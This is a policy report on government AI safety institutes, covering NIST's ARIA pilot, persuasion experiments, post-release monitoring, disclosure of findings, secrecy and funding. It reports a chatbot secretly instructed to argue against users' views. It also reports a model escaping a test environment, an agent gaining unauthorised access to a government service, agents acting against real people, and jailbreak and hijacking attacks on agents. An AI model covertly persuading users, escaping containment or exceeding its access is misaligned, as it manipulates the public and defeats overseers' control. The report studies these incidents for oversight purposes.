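In 2024 NIST launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to test AI systems in conditions closer to real use. Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* described it as an effort to measure how systems perform in society after deployment. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models for the pilot.

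The applications performed harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. A television guide had to avoid spoilers, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect diets and allergies, which tested how systems adapt to individual users. The third application, a travel planner called Pathfinder, had to avoid confidently inventing places and routes.

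NIST tested them at three levels:

- In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of prompts. The meal planner's script had eight, including requests for a barbecue menu for someone with a nut allergy and for meat "the more raw, the better".
- In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules.
- In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip of their own, and then filled in a questionnaire.

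The red-teaming was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled in September and October 2024 (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). NIST also had seven annotators label 508 dialogues from the pilot for problems such as broken rules, outdated information and irrelevant content.

ARIA's measure, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), converts annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. It combines them in a tree, so a reader can trace the overall score back to individual answers. Most branches use averages, but the overall score is the highest of the three levels. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) calculated scores for three applications from 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

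| Risk score out of 10 | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did worst on the script and much better with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The high score on the script also comes from a small sample. CoRIx uses the highest of the three levels' scores as the overall score, so those few scripted answers set it at 6.30. A plain average would be about 4.2. Taking the maximum is cautious, but here it bases the result on the level with the least data.

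Field testers and expert annotators also disagreed about the television guide. The testers found it unhelpful and incomplete, and typically reported no spoilers. The annotators, who read the same kind of session, gave it a moderate score for breaking its rules. Both could be right, because NIST counts it as a violation when an application withholds information it should give. A guide that avoided spoilers by telling people very little would produce this pattern. Even the annotators found violations hard to spot. In their uncalibrated labels, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

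Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models, since each application had a different task and the scores don't yet include uncertainty. Explaining the three levels in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki said that tests with people can reveal effects nobody knew to look for. The programme does not certify products.

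ARIA gives better evidence about use than a question set does, but it doesn't measure the consequences of that use. The questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they cooked it or how they felt the next day. The pilot also had no comparison group planning meals with a cookbook, so it can't show whether the application made meals safer or more dangerous. Adding such a group and a follow-up message a week later would be an inexpensive improvement.

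The programme is still active. On September 18, 2026, NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of such an evaluation for others to use. But ARIA belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not the US centre. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March do not include harm to users, which is consistent with the removal of "impacts" from the Senate text.

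### Two experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is a good subject for tracing how an AI capability leads to effects on people, because researchers have measured both how persuasive AI can be and how much it persuades in conditions close to ordinary use.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK institute, studied the first question in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026). In one of their four experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Each then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

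Compared with the neutral chat, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model was about 3.2 times as effective, although an earlier version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three. Neither ratio is very precise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is more precise, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1.

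The other experiments help to explain the advantage. In policy debates against champion debaters, the AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. The result may therefore not apply to doorstep canvassing, where the canvasser can talk quickly and the other person can see a face.

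The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which conversation partners had given them false information. A test of persuasiveness alone would not show whether the claims were true, so an institute should check that too.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and found that the effects had faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

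Velez and colleagues studied what happens when nobody steers people into a persuasive conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

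The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but probably real.

Part of the gap arose because the covert group had few chances to encounter the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, so a passing remark seems to be a much weaker treatment than a whole discussion.

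Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would risk losing customers.

### What the results imply for a country

For the donation experiment, suppose that five million people in Britain each have one such conversation and £1 to keep or give away. If the averages hold, the AI model would raise

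5,000,000 × £0.213 = £1,065,000

more than neutral chats would, and canvassers would raise £330,000. At ten minutes each, the conversations would take canvassers about 833,000 hours, or a year's work for some 520 full-time staff. A charity using AI would need only computing power. For that reason the difference in supply may matter more than the difference in skill.

These sums depend heavily on the £1, which the researchers had just given people. Nobody knows whether the same conversation would triple a £20 donation from someone's own account. Getting five million people to spend ten minutes typing to a charity would also be difficult, and the experiment gives no evidence about how many would agree.

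Opinion is harder to scale up because the chatbot in the American experiment argued against whatever each person believed. A company with a cause would push everyone the same way, so the measured effect applies only to users who disagree with it. Suppose that 100 million American adults use one chatbot, that half of them disagree with the company's position on a policy, and that the others don't change their minds:

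| Method | People argued with | Effect | Net change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument for eight weeks | 50 million | 1 point | 500,000 |
| One open conversation with all of them | 50 million | 21 points | 10.5 million |
| One open conversation with one in 20 | 2.5 million | 21 points | 525,000 |
| One open conversation with one in 200 | 250,000 | 21 points | 52,500 |

The interval for the covert campaign runs from 800,000 people moved away from its position to 1.85 million moved towards it. The central estimate of 500,000 would still matter in a close referendum. If all of those people voted and changed sides, the gap would change by a million votes.

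By this estimate, open persuasion beats the covert kind only if it reaches more than about one in 21 of the people who disagree. Velez and colleagues think such conversations are rare, and point to the 0.51% of Claude conversations that concerned elections or voting. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. If everyone had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, about a third of users would have at least one:

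1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 0.34.

The true share is probably lower, because people who care about politics will have many of these conversations and others will have none. Most such conversations are also requests for information, and a chatbot that answered each one with a sustained argument would be easy to detect. Still, the 0.51% figure alone is not enough reason to dismiss the open route.

If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the 525,000 would shrink to about 77,000 within five to ten months. A campaign would therefore do best in the last weeks before a vote.

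Other assumptions could raise or lower the covert estimate. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users arguing about a subject such as abortion would probably change their views less. But the researchers also gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did no special training. The effect could be larger if a developer trained a model to persuade, or tilted its answers on many subjects at once.

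Cost is another way to compare AI with existing methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with $10 million could persuade between 135,000 and 208,000 people with chatbots, or 100,000 without them. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would fall far short of giving it control over public opinion. The estimate predates the models of 2026, so an institute should redo it with current ones, focusing mainly on the cost of reaching people.

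### Monitoring after release

Once a system is on the market, an institute can look for its effects directly. Australia's AI Safety Institute monitors how Australians use AI and hopes to learn how it affects families, communities and businesses, though it says those insights are still to come. Its head, Kate Conroy, told a forum in July that the institute would work on immediate harms as well as frontier risks, with attention to the most vulnerable people (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*).

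The Australian government separates "upstream" risks, which come from how companies build models and what the models can do, from "downstream" harms to the people who use or encounter AI systems. According to *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the institute analyses upstream risks itself. For downstream harms, it shares information with regulators, who deal with the harms and tell the institute about gaps in the law.

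The British institute began with a narrower purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described understanding the capabilities and risks of advanced systems as a first step, which would then inform regulation. The institute's staff have since tracked some effects over time, as in the persuasion experiments, but following up experimental volunteers is different from monitoring the public for harm.

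Institutes that want to monitor harm will probably start with incident reports, and they will first need to know how many people use each system. Suppose that reports of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice rise from 40 in one year to 90 in the next, while its users grow from 10 million to 30 million. The rate has fallen from four reports per million users to three, even though the number of reports has more than doubled. If people also became more likely to report incidents, the actual incident rate would have fallen further.

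Two independent lists allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Say that a regulator has 60 complaints about a product, journalists have found 40 cases, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The regulator's list then contains 12 of the journalists' 40 cases, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all cases, the total is

60 ÷ 0.30 = 200.

The two lists together contain only 88 of the estimated cases. The estimation method works only if a case on one list is no more likely than other cases to be on the second. Journalists often follow up complaints, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

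Some harms produce no incident reports because the victims don't know about them. A person who has been covertly persuaded, for example, knows only that they have changed their mind. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot has to put its arguments into words, so outsiders can look for them. An institute could buy ordinary subscriptions, ask the same policy questions every week, and check whether the answers start to favour one side. This needs no cooperation from the developer. It would miss a chatbot that tried to persuade only selected users, so the institute should vary the ages, places and stated opinions of its test accounts.

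Monitoring works best when it starts before release. An institute that expects a new model to increase fraud should record the existing level of fraud, choose a comparison group, and decide how large a rise would justify further investigation. If it starts monitoring only after the first scandal, it will have no reliable earlier figure, and the publicity will have changed how many people report fraud.

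### Whether institutes neglect harm in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, criticised the approach early on. After speaking to dozens of specialists, it argued in *Safety first?* (May 2024) that tests of a model reveal very little about the safety of a product built on it. A company can change the product after the test, and the same product may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Medicines regulators can make firmer judgements because they know what a drug is for, who will take it and whether it works.

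The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with each sector's regulators to test specific products, including AI tools that the government was trying out. It also wanted new laws that would let the UK institute and regulators demand access and block unsafe releases. "Governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI," the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

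Part of this criticism is now out of date. Institutes now study people as well as models, and their uplift and persuasion experiments go well beyond the question sets of early 2024. But most of these studies use paid volunteers and a model that researchers set up for the experiment. They rarely examine a product that a hospital, school or bank has bought and is using, which was the gap that concerned the critics most.

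The usual reply is that other public bodies are better placed to fill that gap. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources considers each sector's regulator or agency best placed to judge how people use AI there and what harm it does. These bodies know their sectors and already enforce the laws. An institute that duplicated their work would have less time for the frontier tests that nobody else can run, and it still couldn't order a company to fix anything.

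This argument is a good one where a regulator is clearly responsible for the problem. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, oversees AI in medical device software, so it is the obvious body to deal with a faulty diagnostic program. Responsibility for a general-purpose chatbot is harder to assign. In one evening it may give a teenager advice about medicines, debt and a violent boyfriend, and each regulator might see only a few complaints and consider the product someone else's responsibility.

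The reply also assumes that regulators can recognise a fault in an AI system when they have evidence of one, which many can't do without help. Suppose a medicines regulator receives 12 reports of wrong doses from the health chatbot. It may be able to obtain the conversations and medical records, but nobody there can work out why the errors occurred. Testers at the institute could rerun the questions in hundreds of variations and find that nearly all the errors occur when users give a child's weight in pounds. The regulator could then require a fix, and its records would help replace the guesses about how many people act on a wrong answer and fall ill.

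Such an arrangement needs an agreed way to pass cases in both directions, and someone has to keep track of the harms that no regulator claims. It would be sensible for the institute to keep a list of these, since it sees systems from every sector. For each harm, staff could record which of the five links already have evidence and who holds the evidence for the others. If no regulator takes up a harm within a year of its listing, the institute should study it itself, even if it can only run a survey and test the public product for a few weeks.

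## Reporting findings and acting on them

Developers, regulators and users need different information from the same test. If a chatbot used in a hospital gives wrong doses, the developer's engineers need the exact questions that produced them so that they can reproduce the fault. The regulator needs to know who could be hurt and how sure the testers are, and the hospital needs to know whether to keep using the chatbot.

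| Audience | What it should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The full finding, with transcripts and the steps that reproduce it | At once for a serious flaw, otherwise as a draft report |
| Government | What the finding means for security or regulation, including sensitive detail | The same day for an urgent danger, otherwise with the final report |
| Public | The model, methods, results and limits, without detail that would help an attacker | After the repair or at an agreed deadline |

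AISI expects independent testing to alert developers to weaknesses that their own testers missed, give governments time to prepare, and give the public a check on companies' claims by people with no stake in the product.

An institute usually tells the developer first, because publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed would help criminals. But a company may not hurry to fix a flaw that nobody else knows about, so security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish even if the company has done nothing. An institute could write the same rule into its access agreements. There is less reason to wait with an open-weight model, since the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The institute should warn the people who defend computer networks as soon as it can.

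### From a test to a repair

The US centre's testers followed this order in 2025, when they built a working attack on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI released its fixes within one business day and later described the flaws publicly.

A working attack is hard to dismiss, and engineers can run it again to check their fix. A general warning that an agent is insecure is much less useful to them. Some problems take longer to fix than others, however well the testers document them. A company can correct faulty software in a day, but it may have to retrain a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

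After the developer makes a repair, the institute should repeat its attack and then try variations. Suppose a jailbreak works on 18 of 20 dangerous requests before the repair and on one afterwards. If a reworded version still works on 11, the developer has only blocked the original wording.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 had a very different outcome. It found in July 2026 that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but Moonshot was about to release the weights, so there was little chance of a fix. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited the finding in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on August 13. He added that K3 had since escaped from another organisation's test environment, and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

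### What a report should contain

When AISI preregisters a test, it states the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This makes it harder for testers to build a dramatic headline around whichever result surprised them.

A reader needs at least nine pieces of information to judge a result. The entries below describe an invented test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version of March 2, with safeguards off |
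| Dates | Tested March 5–16, report published April 20 |
| Access | Through the developer's servers, without visible reasoning |
| Budget | One attempt per task, up to 10 million tokens each |
| Elicitation | The institute's standard agent, with prompts tuned on 15 other tasks |
| Baselines | Previous version solved 9 of 50 tasks, novices with a search engine 4 of 50 |
| Result and uncertainty | 12 of 50 tasks, or 24% (95% interval 14% to 37%) |
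| Not tested | Defended networks, larger budgets, the safeguards customers will get |
| Developer's review | Had five working days, corrected one date, objected to one paragraph that the institute kept |

The "not tested" entry should also give the reason. Testers may have run out of time, or the developer may have refused access, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each.

From these figures, the institute could defend this conclusion:

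> With safeguards off, Model X solved 12 of 50 tasks that involved breaking into small, undefended networks. Its predecessor solved 9. The difference could be due to chance, and attackers with larger budgets might do better.

A press officer who shortened this to "Model X is no more dangerous than its predecessor" would be claiming more than the test can support. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of about 16, so Model X could be anywhere from 10 points worse at these tasks to 22 points better. A newspaper could make the opposite mistake and report that the new model is "a third better at hacking companies", since 12 is a third more than 9. That would ignore the same margin and the fact that the test used simulated networks without defenders, not real companies.

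AISI considers the science of evaluation too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, so a report of test findings should not call a model "safe".

Results are often overstated after the testers have finished, as happened when Lutnick announced the US centre's preliminary findings on DeepSeek. An institute can reduce this risk by having the lead tester approve the press release and the summary for ministers as well as the report. Any claim in the summary that isn't in the report should be removed.

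### How findings lead to action

An institute without legal powers depends on others to act on its findings. Telling the developer is the quickest route, as with ChatGPT Agent, because the developer can change the product and may want to avoid harm or embarrassment. It may also decide that a repair costs too much or makes the product less useful. The institute should record each finding it sends, the reply, any repair and the result of the retest. If it sends 40 findings in a year and developers repair 22, dispute eight and ignore ten, an annual report that mentions only the repairs would hide that a quarter of the findings got no reply.

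Regulators can compel a company to act only if the finding concerns a duty the law already imposes. A medicines regulator can do little with the finding that the chatbot scores 71% on medical questions. It could do more with a specific fault, such as the errors with weights in pounds, and transcripts that its own staff can reproduce.

Other parts of government may have stronger powers and explain their decisions less. The Commerce Department cited national security for its June export controls on two Anthropic models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), but outsiders couldn't tell which tests, if any, had led to the decision. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its technical evaluations, review process and legal authority (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency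 on Frontier AI Export Controls*). An institute that passes findings to an agency with such powers should keep a dated copy of what it sent, so that a court or committee can later compare the evidence with the action.

Governments also buy AI systems, and a buyer can refuse a product without any new law. For example, a department choosing an agent to handle its email might require that fewer than 5% of hijacking attempts succeed. Testers make 200 attempts on each of three products:

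| Product | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| B | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| C | 48 | 24% | 18.6% to 30.4% |

Product A meets the requirement and Product C fails it. The department should ask for more tests of Product B, or a repair, before it signs a contract.

Governments can also use their buying power for reasons unrelated to test results. Earlier in 2026 the US administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. When a government bases a purchasing decision on a test, it should name the test, because suppliers will otherwise reasonably suspect another motive.

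Publication can put pressure on companies because customers, journalists and investors read the results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that the US centre's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also thought open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. The pressure is strongest when a report names the products and lets readers compare them. It has little effect on a company whose customers can't easily switch, or on one that gives its model away and has few customers to lose.

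*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) compares AI testing with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI institute without compulsory powers can test systems and publish the results, but another body has to set any binding standard.

### British and American practice

The UK institute publishes assessments of named models and often reports the number of attempts and the token limit. It also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A report on trends helps a government plan for the next year or two, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots needs results for those products.

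The institute has also published unfavorable findings about itself. Its report on the agents that acted against real people named the models involved and gave the number of runs in which they overstepped. But its joint assessment of Kimi K3 didn't name the American models used for comparison.

The US centre has become much less open in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out that month's executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the centre would probably keep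 testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The pause was partial at first, since assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. By November 8, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It has continued to issue guidance, including October's advice on incidents with AI agents, so the halt seems to apply to findings about particular models.

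A report can also leave out a subject without explanation. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Khanna complained that its latest reports no longer covered the subject. Readers can't tell whether the centre stopped running those tests or ran them without publishing the results.

### The unpublished framework

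The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models around August 1 but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Three of the largest developers therefore knew roughly what the government would ask of them, while smaller competitors and the public did not. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House in September to release the framework.

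Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

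The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office refused that request too on October 30, despite the September agreement. The office had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

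| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, protection of internal advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Protection of internal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

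The first message about trusted partners on this list is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of these partners. Officials were therefore clearing companies for early access five weeks before they finished the framework.

The national security claim is harder to understand. Constantin reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The exemption the government now cites protects only properly classified material. Either the framework contains classified passages that Constantin missed, or officials classified it later. No court appeared to have ruled on the government's grounds by early November.

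### What should stay secret

The institute can easily justify withholding private test questions and working attacks on products that haven't been fixed. It also has a fair argument for hiding the exact threshold at which a model gets extra scrutiny. If developers knew that the threshold was 60%, one of them might stop improving its own test set-up at 59%.

These arguments apply to particular passages. In its letter, the government said it couldn't release any of the 60 pages, including the seven pages of the framework. It is hard to see why officials couldn't black out the thresholds and publish the steps, the deadlines and the way to challenge a decision.

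Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold the 28 messages, because the government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. But a developer's plans for an unreleased model become much less sensitive once the model is released, so this secrecy could expire too.

Companies might also stop sharing models if an institute published everything it found, but the evidence for this is mixed. The UK institute has published unflattering results about models from Anthropic and OpenAI and has continued to test both companies' models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, but not necessarily because of publicity. OpenAI called for a stronger US centre in June, days before news of the pause, so it doesn't seem to have regarded a centre that published reports as a threat.

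If the centre keeps its findings secret, outsiders can't check them, even when the testing is excellent. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the centre can't easily disprove it without publishing its findings.

Readers also can't tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested. Suppose developers release ten models in a year. An institute tests six, finds serious problems in two and publishes only those two warnings. Of the eight models without a warning, four passed and four were never tested. If the institute publishes nothing, a hospital choosing a model wouldn't know to avoid the two with serious problems.

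In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a partial remedy. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the NSA's assessments of models. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

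This would probably catch technical errors, and it would keep hazardous detail among people with clearances. But the research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The public also wouldn't see the results.

Second, the federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company that was refused early access could then see which requirement it had not met. Publishing general criteria need not reveal any customer's name, so the case for this proposal is very strong.

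Another compromise is a public report with a classified annex. In August, senators asked the administration to explain its policy on model access in an unclassified reply, with an annex if necessary (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also wanted a public framework in law. An annex lets members of Congress see what voters can't, but only if officials send it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in October that Commerce had produced no documents in response to her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not the centre in particular.

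An institute that can't publish full reports could at least keep a public register of released models. Each entry would give the version, the dates of testing, the kinds of test, the access the developer allowed, and whether any serious finding remained open. An untested model would appear as "not tested". The register would reveal no attack methods or customer names, and the institute could wait until release day to add a model. Companies might advertise an entry as government approval, so the register should show the untested harms beside the tested ones.

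## Staffing, funding and independence

A public register of tested models costs little to maintain, but the tests require skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Australia is a useful example of how a government plans for both, because its industry department has released many of the institute's founding papers under freedom of information law.

### Australia's plan

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources submitted *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* to ministers in late November 2025. According to an update the following February, the government had provided A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division and have four teams.

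| Team | Duties |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Track new AI developments, the risks they create and harms to people who use AI |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Test advanced systems and do safety research |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advise agencies and regulators, and work with outside experts and the intelligence community |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | Sort requests from other public bodies, follow changes in the law, and track what regulators do about each risk |

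Only one of the four teams tests AI systems. The first A$29.8 million averages A$7.45 million a year. Suppose that each employee costs A$200,000 a year, including overheads, and that a quarter of the money goes on computing and contracts:

7,450,000 × 0.75 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 28 people.

If the teams are equal in size, seven of the 28 are testers. A deep assessment that occupies eight people for six weeks would require more testers than that, so the institute would have to choose smaller tests or find partners.

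The department expected the more complex parts of the institute, including in-house testing of frontier AI, to be working by April 30, 2026. That left five months, including the Australian summer holidays, to recruit specialists and to buy and secure computers.

### What Australia has reported since

In his July speech, Charlton said the institute had been testing frontier models "with technical partners" since its first month of operations. Kate Conroy was in charge, and Paul Salmon was due to start in July as safety science research lead. Other staff had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind.

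The speech is good evidence that testing had begun, but it doesn't show whether the institute met the April target, which was for in-house testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute says it has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. Sharing the work is sensible for such a small team, but an outsider can't tell from this how much the institute could test alone.

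Events have since changed what Australia wants from AI oversight. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a government service that reports Medicare statistics. The prime minister's department reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found that officials had procedures for malicious hackers but not for an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they were slow to consider what it meant for policy and regulation.

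The government backed the review's 18 recommendations (Ofonagoro, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, 2026). On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents and accept third-party evaluations.

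If Parliament passes these plans, the new regulator will be able to act on the institute's findings, which the institute can't do itself. The regulator may also compete with the institute for staff. Few Australians have tested a frontier model, and if the regulator hired ten of them, the institute could have nobody left to run its tests. The two bodies could avoid this by agreeing that the institute will do the regulator's technical work for a fee.

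### Budgets, staff and computing

The British AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year. The US centre gets $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Neither the American centre nor the Australian institute appears to publish a current count of its technical staff.

| | UK institute | US centre | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
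| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | A$7.45 million on average |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No public count | No public count |
| Computing | Priority access to national machines costing over £1.5 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Place in government | Science and technology department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Branch of the industry department |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Director of NIST, acting | Kate Conroy |

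The £1.5 billion is the value of national computing programmes to which the UK institute has priority access, not the institute's own share. The programmes' computers are useful mainly for running open-weight models and for the institute's own research, because closed models usually run on servers their developers control.

For closed models, computing is a bill from the developer. The invented test that used $40,000 worth of tokens would cost $400,000 to run on ten models, which the US centre could afford. But newer models can make good use of much larger token budgets. With 25 times as many tokens, the ten tests would cost

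10 × $40,000 × 25 = $10 million,

which is the centre's whole budget for a year. An institute in that position has to run shorter tests or ask developers to waive the charge.

Other institutes also have small budgets. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* puts Singapore's at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at around A$50 million over five years. It compares these with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the US centre's yearly budget in less than five hours.

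Testing a model is far cheaper than building one, so an institute doesn't need to match developers' spending. With its $10 million, the US centre has produced some of the most detailed public reports on Chinese models. The spending gap is more worrying for hiring, because developers and institutes want many of the same people.

H.R. 9363 covers funding and hiring. The House Science Committee's substitute text would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, double the present budget but only about a quarter of the British one. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. If the bill became law this December, its five-year limit would close the centre about three months into fiscal year 2032, the last year covered by the authorisation.

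The same text lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay, with salaries capped at the vice president's. The limit of 15 doesn't restrict the centre's total staff, because the Secretary could appoint others in the ordinary way. If each expert cost $350,000 a year including overheads, an invented figure, 15 would cost $5.25 million. That is more than half of the current budget but about a quarter of a $20 million budget, so with the larger budget the centre might fill all the special posts and still have money to hire more experts. Congress could raise the limit to 30 for another $5.25 million a year.

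### Dividing the work with others

Partners can supply much of what a small institute lacks, though each brings its own difficulties.

| Partner | What it offers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Knowledge of real attackers, secure buildings | They can rarely publish what they know |
| National laboratories | Weapons scientists and classified facilities | Urgent defence work may come first |
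| Universities | Long studies, volunteers, new methods | They may be too slow for a release next month |
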